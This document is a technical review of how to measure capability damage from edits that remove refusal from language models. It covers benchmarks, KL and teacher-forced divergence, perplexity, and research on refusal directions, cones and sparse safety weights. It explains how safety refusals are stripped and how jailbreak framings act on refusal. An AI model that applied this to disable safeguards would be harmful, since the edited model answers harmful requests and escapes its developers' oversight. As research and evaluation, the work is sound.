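An average over benchmarks can hide one large loss. After the optimised low-rank edit, OLMo-2-32B scored 0.3 points lower on MMLU-Pro, 0.2 lower on GSM8K, 3.7 lower on both IFEval and HumanEval, and 13.2 lower on MBPP. The average change was −4.2 points, even though the model's scores on knowledge and arithmetic questions barely changed and its score on MBPP's short programming tasks fell by almost a third. The simple average also gives HumanEval's 164 problems as much weight as MMLU-Pro's 1,000 questions, so noise on the smallest benchmark can move it considerably.

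Testing each result separately can produce false positives. With five benchmarks, the 42 main models in Young's 2026 study give 210 changes in score. If no edit had any effect, testing each change at the 5% level could still give about ten significant results by chance, roughly half of them losses. Holm's procedure corrects for this by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. With 20 tests, the smallest p-value must be no more than 0.0025 to be significant. Edit B's p-value of 0.04, which was significant on its own, would not be significant even as the smaller of two, because the threshold would be 0.025.

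Several score changes can also share the same error. Olmo-3.1-32B's HumanEval score rose after all four edits, by between 1.2 and 4.9 points (two to eight problems). These rises are weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because each is measured against the same original score. If the original model had been unlucky on a few problems, every edited version would appear to have improved. The rises show how large a change can be without any plausible gain in ability, and falls of the same size deserve the same caution.

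### Abilities that nobody tested

The benchmarks in both of Young's studies consist of separate, fairly short tasks. The 2026 study limited the prompt and answer to 8,192 tokens combined and turned off reasoning mode, in which a model writes a long chain of thought before answering. Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B reason this way by default, so the scores do not measure how the models perform as many people would use them. In the 2025 comparison, Young wrote that the benchmarks might miss, among other things, specialist knowledge, coherence over long texts, and drift over many turns of conversation.

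These gaps matter because small errors have more room to accumulate in long work, though whether they do so after an edit has to be tested. For long texts, an evaluator could place facts early in a 50,000-token document and ask the original and edited models to combine them at the end. For conversations, both models could receive the same task, such as planning a trip over ten turns while the user changes the budget and dates. After the first turn, the models are no longer responding to the same text, because each model's input includes its own earlier replies. A paired test should therefore treat each whole conversation as one question and compare how many tasks each model completed.

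## Divergence from the original model as a warning sign

Benchmarks need questions with known answers and cover only the abilities that someone thought to test. An evaluator can also compare the original and edited models directly by measuring how much the edit changed the probabilities of possible next tokens, usually with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This measure needs no correct answers, and some editing tools use it when searching for an edit, to keep the change small.

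### KL divergence

Let P be the original model's probabilities for the next token and Q the edited model's. The KL divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) ln(P(i) / Q(i))

where the sum runs over every token i in the vocabulary. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise.

For a vocabulary of three tokens with P = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and Q = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the terms of the KL divergence are 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) ≈ 0.108, 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) ≈ −0.081 and 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.1) = 0, which add up to about 0.027 nats. Swapping P and Q gives 0.029, so the order matters. Studies of edited models usually put the original first, to measure how much the edit disturbed it.

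Evaluators measure the divergence on harmless prompts. The original model usually answers these, and an edit that affected only refusal would leave those answers unchanged. A large divergence is desirable on harmful prompts, where a successful edit turns refusals into answers. In the 2025 comparison, Young used 100 harmless instructions and treated a divergence below 0.1 as excellent preservation and one above 1.0 as a significant shift. Correcting an over-refusal also raises the divergence on harmless prompts, so a higher value doesn't always indicate damage.

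Software can miscalculate very small divergences. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) tested a standard software function on two lightly compressed copies of a small Qwen model. The function understated the average divergence by 19.0% for one copy and 4.4% for the other, and returned impossible negative values for 30.2% and 12.3% of the tokens. With a different averaging setting, it returned exactly zero. An evaluator who sees a zero or negative divergence for an edited model should check the calculation before concluding that the edit changed nothing.

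### Change is not the same as damage

In the three-token example, the edit moved 10 percentage points of probability from the first token to the second. This made the model worse if the first token was correct and better if the second was, but the divergence is 0.027 nats either way. For this reason, *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) classes KL divergence as a distance metric and accuracy as a capability metric.

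Most of the evidence on how divergence relates to capability comes from compression, which makes models smaller by rounding or deleting weights. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared two ways of deleting weights from Gemma-3-4B. At the same divergence of 0.10 nats on GSM8K text, one method lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

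*Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) examined compressed versions of two models, Qwen and Devstral. Among the lightly changed versions, those with higher divergence disagreed more with the original, but divergence was only weakly related to whether the changes were improvements. Among the badly degraded versions, higher divergence usually meant lower quality, and these versions accounted for most of the overall correlation between divergence and quality.

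Small divergences can still be reassuring. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) added varying amounts of noise to six models, and all of them kept their original accuracy while the divergence stayed below 0.01. Above that, accuracy fell roughly linearly. The same threshold may not apply to removing refusal, because that edit is targeted rather than random.

A threshold may not carry over from one set of prompts to another either. Felicio measured how often compression changed a model's most probable next token. The relation between this rate and the square root of the divergence varied fourfold across models and texts, partly because a few large shifts can dominate an average KL. Total variation, a simpler measure, tracked the rate much more consistently. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, or 0.1 in the example.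 Nobody has shown that total variation is as consistent for refusal-removing edits, and Felicio warns against assuming that it is for fine-tuned models.

### The first token and the whole answer

To calculate first-token KL divergence, an evaluator gives the original and edited models the same prompts, compares their probabilities for the first token of the answer, and averages the results. This is fast enough to repeat for each candidate edit in a search. But many answers open with a stock phrase, so the edited model can match the original on the first token and still make a mistake later, such as in the third step of a calculation.

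Teacher-forced divergence covers the full answer. The original model first writes an answer to each prompt. Both models then assign a probability to each token of that answer, given the prompt and the original model's preceding words. The measure is the average over all tokens of

ln p(original) − ln p(edited)

where p is the probability that each model gives to the token in the text. "Teacher-forced" means that the edited model always continues from the original's words and never from its own.

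The two measures are on different scales. If the original model writes the first token in the example, the teacher-forced difference is ln(0.7/0.6) ≈ 0.154, nearly six times the KL divergence of 0.027. A limit of 0.1 for first-token KL is therefore a poor guide to an acceptable teacher-forced divergence.

Small per-token differences add up over a long answer. At 0.05 nats per token, the difference over 200 tokens is 10 nats, so the edited model gives that exact answer only e⁻¹⁰, or about 1/22,000, of the probability that the original gave it. This ratio doesn't measure how much worse the edited model's answers are, because a good answer can be worded in many ways, each with a tiny probability even under the original model. In Young's 2026 study, the original Qwen2.5-32B gave its own answers an average log-probability of −0.272 per token, or about −54 over 200 tokens. The extra 10 nats could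 reflect different wording, a wrong answer or both.

Teacher forcing can also hide damage. The edited model always predicts from the original model's text, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes. Felicio notes that measurements at each position don't show how changes compound when a model generates text freely.

The teacher-forced divergence also depends on the choice of prompts. Young's 350 benign prompts came from two safety test sets, and many resemble harmful requests. Nearly all the edits reduced over-refusal on these prompts, so part of the divergence may come from a change that many users would welcome. An evaluator could check this by repeating the calculation with only the prompts that the original model answered.

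### Which measure tracked capability

Young calculated the rank correlation between each measure and the average change in score across five benchmarks for 56 edited models, the 42 main ones and 14 others. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the values. A correlation of −1 would mean that models with higher divergence always had a worse change in score, and 0 would mean no consistent relation.

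| Measure | Rank correlation with capability change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First-token KL divergence | −0.03 | −0.29 to +0.24 |
| Teacher-forced divergence | −0.48 | −0.66 to −0.24 |

Models with a higher teacher-forced divergence tended to lose more capability, while first-token KL barely predicted the loss. The two largest losses came from versions of a modified direction-based edit, even though both versions met the first-token KL limit of 0.1. They lowered the average score by 21.4 points for Gemma-4-31B and 8.1 points for OLMo-2-32B.

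The result applies only to small divergences, because Young's search chose all these edits from versions with a divergence of at most 0.1. A correlation is also harder to detect when one of the measures covers a narrow range, and differences between the original models may have hidden a relation that exists within each model. A first-token KL of 1.6 could still be a good reason to suspect damage.

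With a correlation of −0.48, the ranking by teacher-forced divergence accounts for about 23% (0.48 squared) of the variance in the ranking by capability change. At the ends of the interval, the share would be about 6% or 44%. Some of the remaining variance is noise in the benchmark scores, which would weaken the correlation even if divergence were a perfect measure of damage. The 56 models also come from only ten originals, so they are not fully independent, and the interval is probably too narrow.

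Ranking individual models by divergence can be misleading. After the optimised low-rank edit, OLMo-2-32B had a teacher-forced divergence of 0.055 nats per token and lost 4.2 points on average. Gemma-2-27B had a divergence of 0.161, almost three times as high, and gained 0.2 points. An evaluator with time to benchmark only the model with the higher divergence would have tested Gemma and missed OLMo's loss.

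The published models that removed more refusal than Young's best versions also diverged more from the originals, but their average scores stayed within 1 point of the originals' scores. Their teacher-forced divergences were between 0.085 and 0.151, compared with 0.042 to 0.060 for Young's versions. A high divergence is a reason to run more tests, but tests are still needed when divergence is low.

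### Divergence and remaining refusal

In the 2025 comparison, Young reported a correlation of 0.87 between first-token KL divergence and the number of refusals left after editing. The figure comes from one edited version of each of eight models.

| Model | First-token KL (nats) | Refusals left (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 0.076 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.043 | 16 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.317 | 16 |
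| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.056 | 24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.210 | 25 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.248 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.646 | 42 |
| StableLM-2-12B | 1.605 | 54 |

Young describes this correlation as consistent with a trade-off between changing the model and suppressing refusal. But the correlation is positive, so models that changed more tended to keep more refusals. If removing more refusal required a larger change, and the models were otherwise alike, the correlation would be negative.

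Differences between the models are a more likely explanation. When an edit works poorly on a model, a search may move the model far from the original and still leave many refusals. In the 2026 study, for example, one direction-based edit of Gemma-4-31B left at least 98 refusals on the 100 development prompts at every first-token KL below 3.

The correlation also depends heavily on Qwen2.5-7B and StableLM-2-12B. Without them, it falls to about 0.31, which is weak evidence with six models. The refusal count for Qwen2.5-7B is also doubtful because it comes from keyword matching, which counted far more refusals than a classifier did for an edited version of this model.

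Comparing several edits of the same model shows whether removing more refusal requires changing the model more. The 2026 search did this with keyword counts on the development prompts. For the optimised edit of Gemma-2-27B, the lowest count was 67 refusals out of 100 when first-token KL was limited to 0.05, 16 when the limit was 0.1, and 5 when it was 0.2. The count could not have risen, since a higher limit only adds versions to choose from, but the size of the fall shows that removing more refusal from this model required a larger first-token change.

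Even this is an increase in divergence, not a loss of capability. The 2025 comparison has both measures and the unedited model's scores for only three of the eight models. Mistral-7B had the highest divergence of the three, but its GSM8K score barely changed. DeepSeek-7B had the lowest divergence and lost 4.5 points. Yi-1.5-9B was between them in divergence and lost 18.8 points. Three models can't establish a pattern, but these results don't support the claim that a higher first-token KL means a greater loss of capability.

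### Why selection weakens a measure

A measure becomes less informative once a search uses it to choose edits. Suppose 100 versions of an edit all disturb the model's full answers equally, but their first-token divergences range from 0.05 to 0.15 only because some versions happen to do better on the test prompts. The search keeps the version with 0.05, which looks much safer than the average one but has disturbed the model just as much.

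A search can also favour edits whose effects it doesn't measure. A limit on first-token divergence, for example, doesn't exclude versions that change only the later part of an answer. The more versions the search tries, the more likely it is to find one of these.

Two edits of Gemma-4-31B in Young's 2026 study show how large the gap can be. In the search, both had a first-token KL between 0.05 and 0.1, a difference of at most a factor of two. Their teacher-forced divergence over the full answer differed by a factor of about 40, at 0.007 nats per token for the direction-based edit and 0.279 for the optimised edit. The optimised edit also removed far more refusal, so selection may not be the only reason for the difference.

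The limit changed which edit was chosen in all eight searches for the optimised edit in the larger models, and in 15 of the 24 searches for direction-based edits. In each of these searches, some version above the limit left fewer refusals on the development prompts than the version the rule chose. Selection is most likely to make a measure unreliable under these conditions, but Young did not test this separately. The narrow range of first-token values alone could explain the near-zero correlation.

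An evaluator can reduce the problem by judging the final edit with a measure and prompts that the search didn't use. Teacher-forced divergence was the independent measure in the 2026 study. If tools began to optimise it directly, it would probably become less informative too, and evaluators would need another independent check.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a given text. For a text of n tokens, it is

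exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it, as *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) sets out. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. The lowest possible value is 1, for a model that predicts every token with certainty.

KL divergence measures how much an edited model's predictions differ from the original's, while perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. When the text is the original model's own answers, the teacher-forced divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the edited model's perplexity to the original's. For the optimised edit of Gemma-4-31B, the divergence of 0.279 corresponds to a rise in perplexity from about 1.12 to 1.48, or 32%.

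Evaluators more often use text that people wrote, such as encyclopaedia articles, and the result depends heavily on which text they choose. *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, explains that perplexity is generally lower on text that resembles the training data and can be extremely low on text the model saw in training. A model could therefore still have low perplexity on familiar articles after an edit made it worse at following instructions.

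Averaging over tokens can also hide a decisive error. Suppose a maths solution has 200 tokens, and an edit lowers the probability of one correct digit from 90% to 5%. If nothing else changes, perplexity rises by only about 1.5%, but the model will probably write the wrong digit.

The less accurate of two models can even have the better (lower) perplexity. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a model becomes more confident, its accuracy must rise enough to match or its perplexity will get worse. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions. Model A is right 80% of the time and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 80%, so its perplexity is about 1.65. Model B is right 85% of the time but always gives its chosen answer a probability of 99%. Its perplexity is about 2.01, because whenever it is wrong, it has given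 the correct answer a probability of only 1%.

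## What it means for refusal to be separable

An edit can remove refusal and leave capability intact only if the two are separable inside the model. Researchers use "separable", and related words such as "disentangled", for at least four different claims:

- Refusal is readable if a linear probe can detect it in the residual stream. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in the stream by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold.
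- Refusal is orthogonal to other content if its direction is at right angles to the directions that represent that content, so that their cosine is zero.
- Refusal is independent if changing it leaves the model's other mechanisms working as before.
- Refusal is harmless to remove if removing it causes no measurable loss of capability.

Users care about the last claim, but much of the evidence concerns the other three, and none of them guarantees it.

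### A probe can read what an edit cannot isolate

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, trained a linear probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-2-7B-chat. More than half of the probes distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. The information needed to make this distinction was therefore easy to read, but it was spread across much of the model.

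The researchers then deleted the heads with the most accurate probes. They compared this with deleting individual weights that mattered for refusals but not for ordinary tasks. At the same level of accuracy on ordinary tasks, deleting the heads consistently removed less refusal than deleting the weights.

A probe shows that information is present, but not what the model uses it for. Suppose one number in the residual stream rises whenever a request mentions drugs. The model refuses more often when the number is high, and it also uses the number to choose pharmacological terms. A probe could predict refusal well from this number, but setting it to zero would make the model worse at answering a nurse's questions about medication.

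### How much an edit takes from an overlapping feature

Let r be the refusal direction and u the direction of a useful feature, both of length one, and let c be their cosine. Removing r at full strength turns u into u − c r. The component that remains along u is

uᵀ(u − c r) = 1 − c²

The remaining vector has length √(1 − c²), which is slightly more, because part of it no longer points along u.

| Cosine with the removed direction | Component left along the feature | Length left |
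|---|---|---|
| 0.016 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 99.5% |
| 0.3 | 91% | 95% |
| 0.6 | 64% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 36% | 60% |

The loss grows with the square of the cosine, so a small overlap removes very little of the feature. Two directions chosen at random overlap even less. In a space of d dimensions, the squared cosines between r and any complete set of perpendicular directions add up to 1, so they average 1/d. With 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama-2-7B, a typical cosine is 1/64, or about 0.016, and removing r takes away about 0.02% of the feature. Removing 50 random directions would take away about 1.2%. This fits the very small changes in MMLU scores that Nguyen and colleagues found when they removed random directions.

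However, the refusal direction overlaps with the directions for related content. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated directions for 11 kinds of refusal and other non-compliance in Gemma-2-9B. The cosines between them were typically 0.4 to 0.6, so removing one direction would leave 64% to 84% of another. At the cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 that Son and colleagues measured, removing the direction for safety refusals would leave only 38% to 51% of the direction for lack of knowledge.

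The calculation assumes that later layers measure the feature along u. If a layer measures it along a vector w at right angles to r, then wᵀ(u − c r) = wᵀu, so its measurement doesn't change, even when c is 0.6. The effect can also be larger than the table shows. If a layer responds only when the feature exceeds 70% of its usual strength, a drop to 64% switches the response off. A large cosine is therefore a reason to test for damage, but it doesn't establish how much there is.

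### Right angles do not prevent interference

If u is perpendicular to r, removing r from the stream leaves the component along u unchanged. But later layers combine the two nonlinearly. Suppose a unit in an MLP block outputs max(0, a + b − 1), where a is the amount along r and b is the amount along u. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the output is 0.5. After the edit, b is still 0.5 but a is 0, so the output is 0. Any later step that relied on this output loses it, even though r and u are perpendicular.

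Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, observed this kind of interference between two refusal directions. One was the difference in means that Arditi and colleagues use, and the other came from an optimisation that required it to be perpendicular to the first. Wollschläger and colleagues measured the cosine between each direction and the residual stream, layer by layer, on 128 harmful instructions. Removing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

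They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if removing either one from the residual stream doesn't change the stream's cosine similarity with the other at any layer. When they added this requirement to the optimisation, they found a direction in Gemma 2 2B that still controlled refusal. This direction and the difference in means barely affected each other.

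Representational independence does not guarantee that removing refusal is harmless. Wollschläger and colleagues tested it between refusal directions and on harmful instructions, so their result does not cover arithmetic or coding. Even a refusal direction that was independent of everything else in the model could have uses other than refusal. Suppose a single mechanism detects danger, and the model uses it both to refuse and to add correct warnings to medical answers. Removing the mechanism could leave recall and arithmetic unchanged but would lower the model's score on a test of medical advice.

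In the same study, removing refusal lowered TruthfulQA scores even when the researchers tried to prevent side effects. They optimised a refusal direction with a penalty for changing the model's answers to harmless instructions, and compared it with the difference-in-means direction across seven models. Removing the difference-in-means direction lowered the score by 3.0 to 8.3 percentage points (5.6 on average), while removing the optimised direction lowered it by 1.8 to 4.4 points (3.1 on average). The loss therefore depended considerably on which direction the edit removed.

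### The argument for harmless removal

The case that refusal can be removed without cost rests on three premises:

1. The model represents refusal linearly, as an amount along a direction.
2. One direction captures all of it.
3. Nothing else in the model depends on that direction.

If all three are true, removing the direction removes refusal and nothing else.

The evidence for linearity is good, since Arditi and colleagues could both induce and suppress refusal with the same direction. Later studies mostly keep this premise and dispute the other two. Pan, Liu and colleagues show limits to linearity in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025), where some directions flip between layers and pushing the residual stream too far along any of them degrades the text.

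Arditi and colleagues chose the direction partly for its lack of side effects, so the small changes in MMLU scores are weaker evidence than they seem that nothing else depends on it. They calculated a candidate for every layer and for several positions in the prompt, then selected one that removed refusal when they took it out, induced refusal when they added it, and otherwise changed the model's behaviour very little. Wollschläger and colleagues examined the candidates for a range of models and found that in many of the models, especially the Qwen 2.5 family, most candidates had excessive side effects.

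Most of the published dispute concerns the second premise. That premise matters for capability because an edit removes more from the model if suppressing refusal requires removing several directions instead of one.

### Concept cones

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for whole regions of directions that control refusal, called concept cones. A direction counted as controlling refusal if adding more of it made the model more likely to refuse, and if removing it made the model answer harmful requests while still behaving normally on harmless ones. To find a cone, they looked for a set of perpendicular directions such that any mixture of them with non-negative coefficients also controlled refusal.

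They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. To check a cone, they drew 256 directions from it at random and removed each in turn. In higher-dimensional cones, more of these directions worked poorly. Larger Qwen models supported higher-dimensional cones than smaller ones did, and in Gemma 2 2B the benefit levelled off at four dimensions.

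A cone shows that the refusal direction is not unique, but not that the model has several refusal mechanisms. Suppose a and b are an activation's components along two perpendicular directions, and the model refuses whenever a + b is more than 1.5. A harmful request gives a = b = 1, for a total of 2. Removing either direction lowers the total to 1, and the model answers. Removing an equal mixture of the two lowers it to 0. On a harmless request with a = b = 0, adding 2 along either direction makes the model refuse. Every mixture with non-negative weights works in this example, so the directions form a two-dimensional cone even though refusal depends on a single total. A mixture with equal and opposite weights fails because removing it leaves the total at 2.

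The representationally independent directions found by Wollschläger and colleagues are better evidence for separate mechanisms. They found several in each model, and removing any one suppressed refusal significantly more than removing a random direction. Each new direction worked less well than those before it, either because the search became harder or because models contain only a few. When they removed several together from Gemma 2 2B, each added direction made the edit more effective. Removing several differences in means from different layers did not improve the edit in this way.

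These results suggest that several signals contribute separately to refusal. They don't establish whether the signals feed into a single decision later in the model, as a and b do in the example. Wollschläger and colleagues also optimised all the directions towards the same example answers and refusals, which they acknowledge may have limited how different the mechanisms could be.

### Secondary directions

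Pan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusal, and compared the residual stream before and after. They fitted a linear map to the change and extracted its main directions.

The largest direction in each of the later layers predicted refusal well. Smaller directions responded to features of particular jailbreaks. In layer 14, one responded to words that set up a hypothetical scenario, such as "imagine" and "fictional". Another responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play prompts.

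The researchers then traced how much these directions contributed to the dominant direction in layer 25. The direction for hypothetical scenarios scored −0.108 and the one for ChatGPT scored 0.094, compared with 0.517 for the dominant direction of layer 14. Hypothetical framing therefore made refusal slightly less likely, and mentions of ChatGPT made it slightly more likely.

Removing directions confirmed that the smaller ones matter. One smaller direction responded to prompts that combined an imaginary scenario with an instruction to begin the answer cheerfully. When Pan and colleagues removed it, the model stopped refusing a family of jailbreaks built on this pattern but continued to refuse others. Removing the dominant direction eliminated the refusals altogether. Suppressing most of the smaller directions but not the dominant one also reduced refusal. Pan and colleagues report that general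 performance did not degrade.

Pan and colleagues also found directions that predicted refusal but were almost perpendicular to the one a probe learned. They suggest that the probe's direction is a sum of several signals. A difference in means could also be such a sum, in which case removing it would remove part of each signal.

The method detects only what fine-tuning added, so Pan and colleagues note that it might miss features the model already had, such as the ability to recognise toxic text. Their smaller directions could also be specific to the jailbreaks in the training data, which makes those directions weaker evidence about how a model refuses a plain harmful request.

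### Different directions with similar effects

Two studies from 2026 give some support to the simpler view. Joad and colleagues tested whether their 11 directions also behaved differently. The categories included harmful requests, incomplete questions, tasks beyond the model's abilities and questions that treat the model as human. They added each direction to the streams of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B, and tested the models on 200 prompts, half of which called for refusal.

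In Gemma, adding any of the directions raised the refusal rate to 92–100% on prompts that warranted refusal and 93–100% on benign ones. The style of the refusals differed by direction. One direction made the model stress that it was not human, and another made it say briefly that it did not understand. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as a single control for how often the model refuses.

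Differences are hard to see when a model refuses almost everything, so the researchers also tried weaker settings. They found much the same relation between refusal and over-refusal, with some exceptions. For example, the direction for incomplete questions left Qwen's refusal rates at 50% and 47%, compared with 50% for both before steering.

The results of removing directions were less uniform. Joad and colleagues write that removing the safety direction made safety refusals collapse but left refusal rates at roughly 30% to 50% in the non-safety categories. Their pooled results show a much weaker effect, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. The table gives the share of originally refused prompts that each model no longer refused.

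| Direction removed | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From safety prompts only | 1.8% | 14.1% | 12.5% |
| From prompts of all 11 kinds | 81.1% | 69.5% | 87.1% |

On either account, a direction calculated from safety prompts leaves much of the other refusal in place. The second row shows that one direction can still suppress most refusal if it is calculated from varied enough prompts. Joad and colleagues explain this with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the stream vector into a small number of active features. They found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal, and a larger number specific to one subject or style. All three of their main measures concern refusal, so the results don't show whether using the mixed direction reduces capability more than using the safety direction.

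Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many directions are enough to control refusal. They call a behaviour t-dimensionally steerable if control improves as they use more directions, up to t, and then levels off. They counted a removal as successful only if the model stopped refusing and still responded coherently.

One study tested two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, with one, two, three and five directions. For refusals of harmful requests, one direction was enough in both models, and adding more helped little. All three methods of calculating directions gave reliable control in Qwen, but only two did in Llama. More than one method worked in each model, which is consistent with the finding that the refusal direction is not unique.

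Removing the safety direction did little, however, to suppress refusals when an instruction told the model to refuse everything, including a harmless question about nuclear fission and fusion. Even removing five directions calculated specifically from refusals of harmless questions failed. In Llama, this had little effect. In Qwen, it changed the refusals but also made many responses incoherent, which suggests that the directions overlapped with something required for ordinary text. Removing three or more safety directions from Qwen also began to harm coherence.

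The findings on safety refusals are compatible if several signals contribute to one decision to refuse. An edit could then block that decision by removing any one of several directions. Refusals made because the model was told to refuse, or because it lacks information, would depend partly on something else. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has traced such a decision through a whole model, and Wang and colleagues had only 50 test prompts per setting.

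Removing extra directions from a model's weights could also remove content that its capabilities depend on. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports a similar effect for steering vectors, which researchers add to the residual stream to change behaviours such as power-seeking. These vectors can weaken refusal as a side effect, so the researchers removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction. Removing one dimension best preserved the vector's intended effect. Removing more took out content that overlapped with the intended behaviour, without a proportionate gain in safety.

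### Sparse safety weights

Before the work on refusal directions, Wei and colleagues tested whether refusal could be separated from other abilities in a model's weights. They scored every weight in two Llama-2 chat models by its importance for refusing harmful requests and, separately, for following ordinary instructions. They deleted the weights that ranked high for refusal but not for ordinary instructions. Deleting less than 3% of the weights this way in the 7-billion-parameter model removed nearly all refusal.

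They also divided each weight matrix's output into ranks, each the part of the output along one direction, and got a similar result with less than 2.5% of the ranks. They concluded that the parts of a model critical to safety are sparse and that this may explain why refusal is so easy to remove.

The loss in capability depended heavily on how the ranks were selected. The original 7-billion-parameter model averaged 58% on six tests of reasoning and comprehension. Removing just the most important rank for refusal out of 4,096, without checking whether ordinary tasks also used it, lowered the average to 38%. Another method removed several ranks, but only the parts perpendicular to those most important for ordinary tasks. One version produced this way still averaged 58% and responded to 71% of harmful requests without refusing.

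The most important rank for refusal was probably a direction in which the model's activations are large for any sentence, including refusals. A difference in means largely avoids picking such a direction, because subtracting the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones cancels what the two have in common. This may be why removing one direction lowered Llama-2's score by 20 points in this experiment, while Arditi and colleagues saw hardly any change in MMLU scores.

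The 3% figure is imperfect evidence that removal is harmless. Wei and colleagues accepted edited models with an average score above 50%, so a model could lose up to eight points and still count as keeping its general ability. They also identified refusals by key phrases and tested only Llama-2 models.

Even if a small set of weights is critical to refusal, refusal may also depend on other weights. Wei and colleagues froze the weights most important for safety and fine-tuned the rest on 100 ordinary examples. Without freezing, the fine-tuned model failed to refuse 94% of harmful requests. With 67% of the weights frozen, it still failed to refuse 89%. Fine-tuning may have created new routes around the original mechanism.

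### When later layers compensate

A benchmark score may also stay the same even if the model relied on what the edit removed, because other parts of the model can take over. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, demonstrated this self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They gave it factual prompts, such as a baseball player's name followed by "professionally plays the sport of", and disabled one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with what the same layer produced on other prompts.

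They measured the effect on the logit of the most likely next token, the score that the model converts into a probability. When they disabled an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Some late MLP blocks, which normally lower that token's score, also lowered it less. In the middle of the model, where the effect was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

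Suppose a layer contributes 2.0 to the score of the correct answer. If later layers restore 70% of that when the layer is disabled, the score falls by only 0.6, and the model may still answer correctly. An evaluator who saw only the final answer might conclude that the layer hardly matters.

This experiment disabled whole layers during factual recall, so it doesn't show that models compensate for the loss of a single direction. After a full-strength edit of every matrix that writes to the residual stream, any compensation would have to use other directions. If the edit covers only some layers, the others could restore the removed direction.

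Refusal may recover in a similar way. Joad and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Prakash and colleagues, which found refusal features that stay inactive until an intervention suppresses earlier ones. If such features are common, an edit that removes only the active ones will leave some refusal behind, and also removing the dormant ones would mean changing more of the model.

Compensation by later layers benefits users, who care whether the model still gives the right answer. But these layers may compensate on only some kinds of prompts.

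## What the refusal direction carries besides refusal

How much an edit removes besides refusal depends partly on the requests that researchers use to estimate the refusal direction.

### What an average difference picks up

The usual estimate, the difference in means between harmful and harmless requests, keeps every systematic difference between the two sets.

Suppose a model represents refusal as a 1 along one axis and chemistry as a 1 along another. It refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, and chemistry is the subject of 70% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. The average vector is then (0.9, 0.7) for harmful requests and (0.1, 0.1) for harmless ones. The difference, (0.8, 0.6), is the estimated refusal direction, and it has length one. A harmless chemistry question with the stream vector (0, 1) has a projection of (0.48, 0.36) onto this direction,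 and subtracting the projection leaves (−0.48, 0.64). The edit removes 36% of the chemistry signal and adds a negative refusal signal.

Using more requests of the same kind wouldn't help, because a larger sample only reduces chance differences. If 70% of the harmless requests had also been about chemistry, the difference would have been (0.8, 0), and the edit would not have affected the student's question.

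Arditi and colleagues took their harmful requests from collections of dangerous and abusive instructions, and their harmless ones from a general collection with tasks such as writing a Memorial Day speech. The two sets differ in subject, tone and how dangerous the requests seem. Chat models also refuse most of the harmful requests and answer most of the harmless ones, so the difference in mean activations can't separate refusal from perceived harm.

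Arditi and colleagues examined four base models, which have not been through post-training and do not refuse. On harmful requests, but not harmless ones, the residual stream of each base model aligned closely with the refusal direction of the corresponding chat model. Post-training therefore seems to use a direction that already exists in the base model. The direction must have represented something else before post-training, perhaps harm, and the chat model may still use it for purposes other than refusal.

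The direction also carries some of the style of a refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) splits the refusal direction of Gemma-2-9B into components. Disabling features aligned with one component lowered refusal of harmful requests from 100% to 55%, but the model still declined every question about itself. Disabling features aligned with a second component lowered refusal of questions about the model to 35%, measured by characteristic phrases, and left refusal of harmful requests at 95%. A judge found that this change was mostly in wording. Formal refusals of questions about the model fell from 65% to 40%, while evasive answers rose from 35% to 50%.

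### Overlap with capability and style signals

In *Surgical Refusal Ablation*, Cristofano (2026) argues that much of the damage from removing refusal occurs because the refusal direction overlaps with directions for capabilities and style. Cristofano estimated separate directions for capabilities such as logic, mathematics and coding, and for features of style such as sentiment and the grammar of negative commands. In a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters, the refusal direction had a cosine of about −0.22 with logic and 0.18 with coding, so removing it takes away about 5% of the component along logic and 3% of that along coding.

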